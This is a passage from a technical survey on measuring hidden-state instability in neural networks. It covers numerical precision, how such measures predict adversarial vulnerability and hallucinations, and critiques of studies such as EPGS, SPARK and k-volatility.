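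Steps can also be too large, because the network's response stops being linear. A common way to estimate the slope accurately is to take one step forward and one back, then divide the difference in output by the total distance. In Jones's 64-bit test, this method's error fell with the square of the step size until the step reached about 0.000003, then rose again as rounding error took over. *Derivative Computation in PINNs* (2026) gives the theory behind this V-shaped curve. The best step is proportional to the cube root of the format's precision. That cube root is about 0.000006 in 64-bit arithmetic, 0.005 in fp32 and 0.2 in bf16, but the best step also depends on the function, so these aren't ready-made settings. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) found a usable range in bf16 for GPT-2 Large and recommends choosing the step on the exact model under study.

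Computing products with the Jacobian directly avoids choosing a step size, but rounding still affects the result. *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (2025) found that bf16 caused much larger errors in Jacobian-vector products than in an image generator's output. Rounding can also make backpropagation fail. In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026), bf16 and fp32 results agreed for most texts, but in four sequences the error near the input was 14 to 117 times as large as the correct gradient.

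Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, found a case where even an accurate gradient is of limited use. With image prompts in Gemma-4-12B, adding relative noise of one part in a million to the hidden states barely changed the lower layers' fp32 gradients. With noise of one part in 10,000, only 3 of 10 gradients kept a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the original. Lee measured gradients for small trainable weights but traced the problem to the gradients of the hidden states. A gradient that changes this quickly can't predict the effect of a 1% displacement, regardless of the numerical format used to compute it.

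These results suggest the following procedure for measuring gain:

1. Run the clean and perturbed inputs on the same hardware, in the same format and with the same batch size.
2. Repeat the clean run at other batch sizes and record the displacement at every layer of interest. This gives the floor. If it is zero, use the sweep in the next step to find where rounding takes over.
3. Vary the step size over several powers of ten, in several directions, and plot the gain.
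4. Look for a range where the gain is steady and the displacement is at least ten times the floor. Kent's susceptibility ratio, which barely changed over a thousandfold range of sizes, passes the first of these checks. For Llama in bf16, with a floor of 1.3% and a relative gain of 2, the perturbation would have to be at least 6.5% of the state's length. If the response is no longer linear at that size, switch to fp32.
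5. Report the format, the range of step sizes, and both the median and the mean gain. A median of zero with a huge mean is a sign of the staircase. If a jump might be the border of a stable region, repeat the sweep at higher precision: a real border should stay where it is, while a rounding jump should move or shrink.

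## Testing the measures against attacks and corrupted inputs

A gain that stays steady across step sizes and well above the rounding error is a real property of a network, but it may be unrelated to which answers fail. To find out, researchers have to compare it with failures they observed independently. Several published comparisons of this kind provide weaker evidence than they appear to.

### What a sound test needs

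Researchers should choose the outcome, the measure and the layer before they look at the scores. For an image classifier, the outcome might be whether the predicted class changes when an attacker can alter each pixel by up to 8/255. A team that tries five measures at 30 layers has 150 scores, and even if all of them are useless, seven or eight will on average pass a test at the 5% level. Testing the chosen score on new inputs and new kinds of perturbation guards against this. Hu and colleagues tested on new questions and new kinds of rewrite, but they did not test their choice of layers in this way.

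The score also has to predict the outcome better than the margin does. Researchers need to rule out anything that could affect both the score and the outcome, such as prompt length or perturbation size.

A measure can be higher in networks that are easier to attack without showing which inputs to a given network are fragile. Suppose network A has a gain of about 2 and an attack flips 10% of its answers, while network B has a gain of about 8 and the attack flips 40%. If the flipped inputs within each network have the same gains as the others, gain predicts flips with an AUROC of 0.5 in each network, no better than chance. But if we pool equal numbers of inputs from both, the AUROC is 0.70, because a high gain mostly indicates that the input went through network B. Kent's correlation between susceptibility and accuracy under attack has this limitation.

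Correlations across a few architectures are unreliable even for comparing architectures, because the networks also differ in size, training and other ways. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes two studies of ImageNet classifiers. One tested 18 models and found that the more accurate ones were less robust to attack, while the other tested eight and found the opposite.

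Researchers studying generalisation, meaning how well a network does on data it wasn't trained on, faced this problem earlier. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that most papers tested their proposed measures on only a small set of models. Jiang and colleagues trained over 10,000 networks, systematically varying the training settings, and found surprising failures among more than 40 measures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues against averaging the results of such experiments, because a good average can hide settings in which a measure fails. It proposes that a measure should predict reasonably well in every setting, and reports that all the measures had trouble predicting the effects of changing a network's width and depth.

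### Predicting which pictures an attacker can flip

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, ran a test that meets most of these requirements, using the margin itself as the score. They attacked 32 adversarially trained image classifiers on 10,000 test pictures, searching for the smallest change to each picture that flips the classifier's answer. They counted a picture as vulnerable if the change they found was at most 8/255 per pixel. For each network, they then checked how well the margin on the clean picture separated vulnerable pictures from the rest.

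The AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 in 30 of the 32 networks, and 0.83 and 0.67 in the other two. The network with 0.83 was one of the most robust, with 64% of its answers still correct under attack. Another network kept only 19% of its answers correct, yet its margin had an AUROC of 0.97. So a network's robustness is a poor guide to whether a score can find its fragile inputs.

A low Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. Suppose the margin can change by at most 1 per unit of change to the picture, and flipping the network's prediction takes a change of 1 for one picture and 3 for another. Their margins can be at most 1 and 3, but they could be 0.9 and 0.2, which would give the safer picture the smaller margin.

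For the two weak cases, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the distance to a flip from the final hidden state, using 5,000 training pictures whose distances they had measured with the attack. This raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.88 in one case and from 0.83 to 0.94 in the other, so the hidden states contained information about fragility that the margin didn't capture. The estimates still produced many false alarms. For the weaker network, catching 95% of the vulnerable pictures meant also flagging 51% of the robust ones, down from 83% with the margin.

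These results are a strong baseline for more complicated measures, at least in networks with adversarial training. In an ordinary network, an attack of this size changes the network's answer for almost every picture, so there is little difference between pictures for a measure to predict.

### Ranking 48 digit-reading networks

Ismalej and colleagues compared accuracy with the movement of hidden states in 48 small networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each network had two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units, and learned from only 1,000 images. Three had ordinary training. The other 45 each had adversarial training with one of three attacks at one of five strengths, from "Extreme Low" to "Extreme High". Each combination of attack and strength had three random seeds.

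All three attacks compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and take a single step of nominal size $\epsilon$:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
- The $\ell_2$ attack scales the gradient so that its Euclidean length is $\epsilon$.
- The $\ell_\infty$ attack scales the gradient so that its largest entry is $\epsilon$.

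They ran clean and attacked versions of 1,000 test images through each network and recorded the 64 values in the second hidden layer. They used these to compute normalised displacement, MMD and neighbour recovery, defined earlier.

When each network faced the attack it had trained on, the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks looked the most robust. At High strength they lost 8.9 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 18.6 for the FGSM-trained networks and 22.0 for the $\ell_2$-trained ones. But on average over all three attacks, their hidden states moved the furthest. At High strength, the displacement was 15% of the typical distance between clean states, and only 55% of the attacked images had their own clean version among their ten nearest neighbours. At Extreme High, the displacement was 23% and only 30% of the images did. The FGSM-trained networks' hidden states moved the least and most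 often had the clean version among those neighbours. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and geometry can rank the same defences in opposite ways.

The reversal comes from testing the networks on attacks of unequal strength. FGSM and the $\ell_\infty$ attack use the same $\epsilon$, but the $\ell_\infty$ attack changes a pixel by the full $\epsilon$ only where the gradient is largest and changes the other pixels less. At Medium strength, its perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 0.16, compared with 0.67 for FGSM. Networks with ordinary training lost 5.5 points of accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 23.2 under FGSM. The $\ell_\infty$-trained networks were therefore tested on by far the weakest attack, as Ismalej and colleagues point out.

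Their full results also include every network's accuracy under every attack. At High strength, the losses in percentage points were as follows.

| Training | FGSM | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.7 | 46.4 | 12.7 |
| FGSM | 18.6 | 23.9 | 4.1 |
| $\ell_2$ | 23.1 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 37.8 | 32.0 | 8.9 |

The $\ell_\infty$-trained networks did worst of the three defended groups in every column, and the same is true at Medium and Extreme High. Averaging each row ranks FGSM training first, then $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ and ordinary training, the same order as displacement gives. The two kinds of measure also agree when both use each network's own attack. At High strength, the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks lost less accuracy than the FGSM-trained ones and also had a smaller raw displacement, 7% compared with 15%.

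The measures still differ in degree. Under the strongest FGSM attack, $\ell_\infty$ training reduced displacement 55% as much as FGSM training did, but reduced the loss of accuracy only 25% as much.

One limitation of the geometric ranking is that the attacks take a single step. A network can learn to resist that particular step and remain vulnerable to others, and the FGSM-trained networks show a sign of this. At Extreme High strength, they classified 53% of images correctly under FGSM but only 39% under the $\ell_2$ attack, even though the $\ell_2$ perturbations were little more than half as long. In the networks with ordinary training, FGSM did more damage than the $\ell_2$ attack. The FGSM-trained networks might not still rank first against an attack that takes many steps.

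The other is that Ismalej and colleagues took their main geometric measurements on a three-dimensional map of the hidden states. They made the map with M-PHATE, a method that builds a graph of similar states and then places them in a few dimensions. In the graph, a link joins each clean state to its attacked version, with weight

$$\exp\!\left(-(d_i/\sigma)^2\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the two and $\sigma$ is the average of these distances. Doubling every $d_i$ also doubles $\sigma$, so the weights stay the same. If these are the only links between clean and attacked states, an attack that added the same vector to every state would produce the same map however long the vector was. The map also makes neighbour recovery look much worse. In the networks with ordinary training, under FGSM at High strength, the rate was 87% in the original 64 dimensions and 25% on the map.

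The raw hidden states support the geometric ranking only in part. Under FGSM, the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks had the largest squared MMD of the defended groups from Medium strength up, as on the map. Under the $\ell_2$ attack, they had the smallest. The values for that attack at Extreme High strength were:

| Training | Raw hidden states | Three-dimensional map |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0089 | 0.0076 |
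| $\ell_2$ | 0.0072 | 0.0076 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0065 | 0.0140 |

With three seeds per group, the gap between 0.0072 and 0.0065 could be due to chance. But the large disadvantage of the $\ell_\infty$-trained networks on the map does not appear in the raw states, so the claim that they came last on every geometric measure depends on the embedding.

### Prompt length as a confound

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, set out to use hidden-state responses to diagnose why language models fail at reasoning problems. They add Gaussian noise of size $\epsilon$ to the input embeddings $K$ times and compute a susceptibility for each layer:

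$$\chi_l(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\|\tilde r_{l,k} - r_l\|}{\epsilon\,(\|r_l\| + \tau)}\right)^2.$$

Here $r_l$ is the clean state at layer $l$, either at the last token or averaged over several tokens, $\tilde r_{l,k}$ is the same state with the $k$-th noise sample, and $\tau$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formula gives the squared relative displacement per unit of noise, averaged over the samples. Averaging this over a chosen set of layers gives one score, $\chi$, for each prompt.

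On problems about graphs, the score tended to fall as the problems got harder, although the researchers had expected unusually strong or unstable responses near the difficulty at which a model starts to fail. Harder problems had larger graphs, which took more tokens to describe, and longer prompts had lower scores.

When the state is an average over tokens, the averaging alone can produce this effect. If the noise moves $T$ token states in independent directions, the displacement of their average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and its square to $1/T$. A prompt four times as long would then have a quarter of the susceptibility, even if the model handled both prompts the same way.

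To correct for length, Zhang and colleagues fit a line to the logarithms of the score and the token count within each type of problem:

$$\log(\chi + \tau) = a + b\log T + \xi.$$

The residual $\xi$ is the corrected score. It is positive when a prompt's response is stronger than usual for its length. Suppose $b$ is −1 and a typical 100-token prompt has a score of 8. A typical 400-token prompt then has a score of 2. A 400-token prompt with a score of 3 scores lower than the typical 100-token prompt, but its response is 50% stronger than its length predicts, so its residual is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

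The correction removes only the part of the length effect that follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. If difficulty and length are almost perfectly correlated, it also removes most of any real effect of difficulty. A better test would include short hard problems and long easy ones, or pad the same problem with irrelevant text.

Zhang and colleagues caution that susceptibility measures the strength of a response and does not directly predict whether an answer is correct. When they used the scores to choose examples for steering Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on 500 maths problems rose from 82.4% to 83.8% with the raw score, 84.8% with the corrected score and 85.6% after adding a measure of how consistently the layers moved.

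Researchers can also control for a confound, such as displacement size, by matching. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) compares pairs of perturbations that move the same hidden state by distances within 10% of each other. It found pairs in which one perturbation changed the output distribution at least twice as much as the other, measured by KL divergence. These pairs appeared in different architectures and layers, in both language and vision models. Displacement size can't explain the difference in effect, because the distances are almost equal.

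### k-volatility

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, avoid choosing a perturbation at all. Their measure, k-volatility, compares pairs of ordinary inputs. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, it is

$$\sigma^k(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\left[\frac{|\mathcal{L}(x,y) - \mathcal{L}(x',y')|}{\|h_k(x) - h_k(x')\|}\right],$$

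where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss, $h_k$ is the hidden state at layer $k$, and the average is over other labelled inputs. If two film reviews have losses of 0.1 and 2.1 and their hidden states are 4 apart, the pair contributes 0.5. If the states are only 0.5 apart, it contributes 4. A high value means that the model does well on one input and badly on another that it represents in almost the same way.

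This resembles a Lipschitz constant but uses an average instead of the maximum, so a few extreme inputs have less influence. It works for text because it needs no distance between the inputs themselves. However, it needs labels and, like the noise size in APEX, depends on the scale of the hidden states.

Sun and colleagues tested volatility on seven language models they had trained to classify film reviews. For each model, they averaged volatility over all layers and compared it with the success rate of TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones. Volatility alone explained 35% of the variance in success rates. Model type and size explained 28%, and all three together explained 48%.

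These figures are weak evidence because they come from only seven models. A single unrelated predictor would explain 17% of the variance on average, and would explain 35% or more about one time in six. The combined regression effectively has four predictors, and four unrelated predictors would explain 67% on average in ordinary regression. Sun and colleagues used ridge regression, which lowers this figure by penalising large coefficients. Larger models also tended to have lower volatility, so model size may be a confound.

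Almost all the models had low volatility in their late layers, yet volatility there best predicted how vulnerable a model was. The layer with the highest value is therefore not necessarily the most informative, as Labiosa and colleagues also found for displacement. However, Sun and colleagues divided the models' depth into nine parts and tested only seven models, so some part was likely to stand out by chance.

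Their training experiment is stronger evidence that volatility matters, because they changed it directly by adding a penalty on k-volatility to the training loss. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 48% to 75% for BERT, from 64% to 88% for GPT-2 and from 54% to 89% for T5. Gains on a set of deliberately difficult sentence pairs were mostly small. The penalty may have worked partly by changing something else, and the experiment doesn't show that the score can identify the vulnerable inputs of an existing model.

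### Statistical tests for similarity measures

CKA and related measures need validation too, because researchers already use them to assess the effects of corrupted inputs. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) compares a model's hidden states for the same brain or body scans with and without imaging faults. It uses CKA and a measure of how many directions the states occupy. The comparison needs no diagnoses or other labels, and it separates changes in the hidden states from problems in any classifier added later. But a fall in CKA is a reason for concern only if CKA responds to changes that matter and not to others.

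In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, turned these two requirements into tests. A measure should be sensitive, meaning that it registers changes that affect what a network can do. It should also be specific, meaning that it doesn't react to unimportant ones. They compared CKA with two other measures:

- Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over.
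- PWCCA looks for directions in the two sets along which the states are most strongly correlated.

The sensitivity test involved deleting directions from BERT's hidden states, starting with those along which the states varied least. A measure counted as detecting the deletion once it registered a larger change than the usual difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. At the last layer, CKA detected the deletion only after 97% of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the states had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance detected the deletion at 85% and PWCCA at 55%.

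CKA misses these changes because it depends on the fourth power of the spread in each direction. If the states have a spread of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, deleting the second direction leaves CKA at 0.99995, even when the network's output depends only on that direction. PWCCA was instead too sensitive. Its similarity score was lower for the same layer in two BERT models with different seeds than for distant layers within one model.

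Ding and colleagues then collected many versions of a network, took the most accurate as a reference, and computed the rank correlation between each version's distance from the reference and its difference in accuracy. The correlations were 0.76 to 0.91 when the versions came from different layers of BERT. For 100 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, tested on 19 kinds of corruption such as noise and low contrast, the average correlation was only 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA. The hidden states in this test came from clean images, so the result shows that differences between networks' hidden states on clean images don't predict differences in their accuracy on corrupted ones. Comparing clean and corrupted states within one network could still be useful.

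In *ReSi*, a later and larger benchmark, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. They asked, for instance, whether a measure can distinguish networks trained on correct labels from those trained on random ones, and whether networks with less similar hidden states also give less similar outputs. For the second question, they compared only networks that differed in random seed, which removes the confounds of comparing different architectures.

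No measure did well on all the tests. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Even for one set of BERT models, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the similarity of their output probabilities, but −0.06 with the similarity of their accuracy. These two outcomes can differ because equally accurate networks can make different mistakes. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which proposes new measures and tests them on the same benchmark, also reports that performance depends heavily on the task.

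None of the six tests in ReSi compares clean and perturbed runs of the same network, so a high rank in ReSi is not evidence that a measure detects instability. Similarity measured over a whole set of states can also be misleading about particular inputs. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compared the hidden states of image classifiers on ImageNet and found that overall similarity scores were higher for images on which the networks disagreed than for those on which they agreed.

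## Whether unstable hidden states indicate wrong answers

In most of those tests, a failure was an answer that changed under an attack or an edit. People who use a language model usually worry instead that the answer was wrong in the first place. An answer is robust if it stays the same under small changes to the input or the hidden states, and correct if it matches the facts. The stability radius doesn't depend on the facts, so in the first toy model it is the same whether the right answer is A or B.

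Instability and error can still go together in practice. When a model is unsure, its answer is easier to flip and more likely to be wrong, but the margin already shows this. A measure of instability would be more useful if it could pick out confident errors, which the margin misses. It plausibly could, because a model learns a well-known fact from many texts that support each other, so a small disruption makes little difference. A confident error may rest on a few accidental patterns and so be more fragile. Two studies tested versions of this hypothesis and reached opposite conclusions.

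### Confident errors with ordinary gain

Okutomi (2025) argues in *False Fixed Points* that some wrong answers are stable, coherent and confident. The test used yes/no factual questions in 11 subject areas and compared questions with confident correct answers to questions with confident wrong ones. Confidence was the stated probability of being right.

For each question, Okutomi added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in the input embeddings, 40 times. The table shows how much higher the last token's average gain at the final layer was for confident errors.

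| Model | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.2% | −2.8% to +7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +6.1% | −1.0% to +13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.4% | −5.9% to +6.9% |

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two groups are the same, because a small or noisy study can produce one even when the groups differ. Okutomi set an equivalence margin of 10% and counted the groups as equivalent only if the whole interval lay between −10% and +10%. Llama and Qwen met this criterion. DeepSeek's result is inconclusive because its interval includes zero but extends to +13.2%, which is outside the margin.

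The choice of 10% is a judgement, but even a gap that large would help little in spotting individual errors. If the gain's standard deviation across questions is 20% of its mean, a 10% gap gives an AUROC of only about 0.64.

Okutomi also tested DeepSeek and Qwen at eight noise levels from 0.0025 to 0.05, and the gap stayed small at all of them. In two smaller models, confident errors had slightly lower gain than confident correct answers. Rewording the questions gave a less clear result. In Qwen, the relative displacement averaged 0.196 for correct answers and 0.221 for errors, a gap of 13%. The gap in DeepSeek was 8%. Okutomi treats both gaps as small, although Qwen's is outside the margin used for noise. Both nearly vanished when the prompt told the model to check its own answer critically.

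More seriously, the paper doesn't make clear which model's errors define the groups. The only answers it describes for these questions came from GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, while the hidden states came from the three open models. If GPT-4.1 mini's answers defined the groups, the test measured Llama's hidden states on questions that a different model got wrong. Suppose Llama's gain is 20% higher on questions it gets wrong than on questions it gets right, and Llama is wrong on 60% of the "wrong" group and 20% of the "correct" group. The measured gap would then be only about 8%.

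The test also measures how far the hidden states move, not whether the answer changes, so it can't show that the wrong answers are hard to change. It is evidence against a difference in average gain.

### EPGS

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed reached the opposite conclusion in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (ICML 2026). They proposed that facts lie where the model's loss is flat, and that confident errors lie where it curves sharply. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to an answer. Its gradient measures how quickly the loss changes as each weight changes, and its curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes.

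Measuring curvature directly is expensive, so they designed a score called embedding-perturbed gradient sensitivity (EPGS):

1. Let the model answer the question, and treat its answer as if it were correct.
2. Use a separate program to find the main name in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan", and compute the loss on those tokens only.
3. Compute the gradient $g$ of this loss with respect to the weights of the last transformer block.
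4. Add Gaussian noise to the question's embeddings and compute the gradient $\tilde g$ for the same answer.
5. Combine the two gradients:

$$S = \|g\|\,\bigl(1 - \cos(g, \tilde g)\bigr).$$

If the noise turns $g$ by 60 degrees, the score is 5 when $g$ has length 10 and 0.5 when $g$ has length 1.

To test the score on confident errors, they sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where the answers agreed in meaning. Some of these consistent answers were right and others were wrong. The baselines included semantic entropy (which measures how much the meanings of sampled answers differ), the entropy of the token probabilities, the model's own judgement of whether its answer was false, and two measures of the spread of hidden states. The table compares the AUROC of EPGS with that of the best baseline in each row.

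| Model | Questions | Best baseline | EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.698 |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | 0.622 | 0.737 |
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 0.675 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD | 0.664 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 0.761 | 0.766 |

EPGS came first every time, but by a large margin only on SQuAD. Semantic entropy was also at a disadvantage because it measures disagreement, and the selection had removed most of it.

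On unselected questions, EPGS had the highest AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset when answers were graded by an automatic measure of similar meaning, but in only six when they were graded by word overlap with the reference answer. Liew and colleagues attribute the difference to word overlap rejecting valid paraphrases, which is reasonable, but part of EPGS's lead clearly depends on how one defines an error.

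They also checked the link to curvature on 50 correct and 50 wrong answers from Llama-3-8B, all with a probability above 80%. For each answer, they used power iteration to find the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. It had a correlation of 0.855 with EPGS and averaged 2.5 times as large for the wrong answers as for the correct ones.

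### Testing the assumptions behind EPGS

The theory behind the score assumes that the gradient is zero at the model's own answer, so any gradient that appears after adding noise must come from curvature. But the score multiplies by the length of the clean gradient, so if that length were zero, every question would score zero.

The assumption isn't realistic either. Training reduces the average loss over a huge dataset, and this average can be at a minimum while the loss on individual answers still has a slope. For example, if the model gives its answer a probability of 90%, some change to the weights will normally raise that probability to 91%.

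Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives its answer a probability of $p$. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin then has size $1-p$, and the curvature is $p(1-p)$. Lowering $p$ from 99% to 81% makes the slope 19 times as large and the curvature about 16 times as large, so both depend strongly on confidence even among answers above 80%. This shared dependence could explain much of the correlation of 0.855, and EPGS may partly work by finding the less confident answers within a confident group.

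A simple check would be to score answers by the length of the clean gradient alone, or by the probability of the name alone. Liew and colleagues do not report either result. Their entropy baseline covers the whole answer, including filler words, and they found that EPGS also gets worse when it includes those words.

Their other experiments give some reason to suspect that the noise itself contributes little. At the default setting, the noise was between 8 and 47 times as long as the embeddings it was added to. Noise that large nearly erases the question and is far outside the range where the theory's local approximation applies. With noise a hundredth as large, the AUROC for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA was still 0.813. Noise size mattered more for Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, where the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80. Adding the words "Please answer this:" instead of noise gave the same AUROC to four decimal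 places in all six comparisons. That may be a copying error, but adding other phrases also gave similar results.

Liew and colleagues conclude that the sharpness around confident errors is a large-scale feature of the loss, so the size of the noise hardly matters. Another explanation is that the gradient computed without noise already contains most of the useful information.

They also acknowledge that EPGS may flag rare facts as errors, because a model may have memorised a rare fact from very few examples. They consider this caution desirable in high-stakes uses. However, a high score may only indicate that the training data contained few relevant examples, which makes an error more likely but does not show that the answer is wrong.

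### Whether both results can be right

The two studies measured different things, so both can be right. In the two-answer case, suppose a confident error has a margin of 2, a correct answer has a margin of 5, and the same noise displaces both hidden states equally. Okutomi's measure would be the same for both. But the size of the slope, $1-p$, is 12% for the error and 0.7% for the correct answer, so the first factor in EPGS could be about 18 times as large for the error.

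The two studies also selected their questions differently. Okutomi used yes/no questions and stated confidence, which can be high even when the margin is small. Liew and colleagues used open questions and required several sampled answers to agree. They also judged each model on its own mistakes, which favours EPGS as evidence about a model's own errors.

Neither study used mainly small perturbations. By Liew and colleagues' measurements, noise of 0.01 in Llama-3-8B is 1.4 times as long as the embeddings. If the embeddings in Okutomi's Llama model have a similar scale, the noise may have pushed the hidden states about equally far for every question, hiding a difference in how much the model amplifies small changes. Under the same assumption, the smallest noise Okutomi tested was about 35% as long as the embeddings, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

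A direct comparison would involve computing both scores for the same model's own answers to the same questions, and matching right and wrong answers by the probability of their key tokens. If EPGS still separated right answers from wrong ones, instability would provide information about correctness that confidence doesn't.

### Basins and committed trajectories

Two papers from 2026 describe wrong answers as stable states that a model enters and does not easily leave. If they are right, a low gain could be a sign of a wrong answer.

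*Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) defines a basin as a ball around the average hidden state for prompts with almost no content, such as "The". Hidden states inside the ball should stay there through later layers and produce the same output whatever the prompt was. The model would then write something fluent that ignores the question.

They prove that if every layer in a block multiplies a state's distance from the centre by at most $\alpha < 1$, a state that enters the ball can't leave within that block. With $\alpha$ = 0.9, ten layers reduce the distance to at most 35% of its original value. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that layers shrink distances, which still needs to be justified. Another theorem derives the shrinking from more basic assumptions, but one of these is that layer normalisation always brings nearby states closer together.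 As explained earlier, it can push them apart when a state's standard deviation is small.

Their main experiments test how well hidden states separate correct answers from hallucinations, using the average state of each labelled group. They expected clear separation on questions with one right answer and overlap on common misconceptions. In three small models, the AUROC was about 0.98 on the first kind of question (from the HaluEval benchmark) and 0.74 to 0.77 on the second (from TruthfulQA). In the two largest models, the pattern reversed:

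| Model | One right answer | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.571 | 0.944 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.704 | 0.939 |

On a third benchmark, MuSiQue, layers 1 to 3 of three models separated right from wrong answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Perfect separation that early suggests a superficial difference between the answers, such as length or wording. In any case, two groups can be easy to separate without either being a basin.

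*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) studied how a model reaches a wrong answer when it could have given the right one. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed each of 61 prompts 20 times with random sampling. For 27 prompts, it gave at least two correct and at least two wrong completions. For example, it completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with Naypyidaw, the correct answer, in some runs and with Yangon in others.

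Akarlar then used activation patching between correct and wrong runs of the same prompt, replacing the last token's state at a single layer, early in the completion. Inserting a state from a wrong run into a correct run made the answer wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, at layer 20. Inserting a state from a correct run into a wrong run corrected the answer in at most 33.3% of trials, at layer 24. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that it is much easier to make a correct run go wrong than to correct a wrong one.

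Base rates might explain much of this asymmetry. When Akarlar sampled the same prompts again without a patch, only 10.4% of the answers were correct. If a patch just disrupted a run and the model then answered as it usually does, we would expect few corrections and many new errors. Across all 27 prompts, 55% of ordinary samples were wrong and 32% were correct. Akarlar ran control patches, using states from other prompts or other wrong runs, only for the corrections and not for new errors.

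Each rate also comes from 24 trials, and the highest rates come from the best of 28 layers. Patching layer 20 at the first step caused errors in 87.5% of trials in one experiment but 58.3% in another with the same setting. Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory.

Patching four successive steps instead of one raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, which Akarlar takes as a sign of a deep basin. But patching four steps in the other direction also raised the error rate, from 58.3% to 75.0%. In both cases, inserting more of another run made the output more like that run.

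Akarlar also trained a probe to predict how often each prompt would lead to a wrong answer, using the hidden state before the first generated token. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.776 with the actual rates, but the correlation was only −0.05 within the prompts about invented people and things, and −0.20 within those with a false premise. The probe had probably learned to recognise the kind of prompt, which can also be identified from the prompt's text.

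### What hidden states add to the output

A hidden state can predict errors well and still add little to information that is easier to get. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much it adds. They built a strong baseline by training separate classifiers on the prompt, the answer, its length and format, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples, and combining the classifiers' scores. They then added a classifier that used a hidden state from about 70% of the way through the model.

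They used two cybersecurity tasks, one testing recall and the other multiple choice. In the recall task, the model had to produce the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness. They counted an answer as an error only if the number didn't exist, so a real number for the wrong entry counted as correct. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors. For both tasks, the baseline includes the model's full response.

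| Task | Model | Baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Hidden states alone performed much better in the recall task, but adding them to the baseline helped far less there. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, so the answer already contained most of the information the hidden state could provide. The gain was also small because there was little room for improvement. In all four rows, the gain was between 14% and 17% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score.

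The gain from hidden states also shrinks as the baseline improves. For Llama on multiple-choice questions, it was 0.060 when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option, and fell to 0.039 when Li and colleagues added the full response. Removing the token probabilities and repeated samples increased the gain but made the combined detector worse.

This study tested hidden states from a single clean run, so it doesn't show whether perturbation scores would add more or less. A perturbation score might contain information that a simple classifier can't read from one state. Researchers could test this by adding gain or EPGS to the same kind of baseline and measuring how much the AUROC rises. The existing experiments compared EPGS with other detectors one at a time, so they don't show how much it would add to all of them combined.

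## Computing the measures while a model is running

An instability score can help during use only if the system can compute it before someone acts on the answer. A running model receives each prompt once, normally with no clean version to compare it with, while other requests wait for the same hardware. Some measures need almost no computation beyond the normal run, while others multiply the computation by ten or more.

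### What each measure needs

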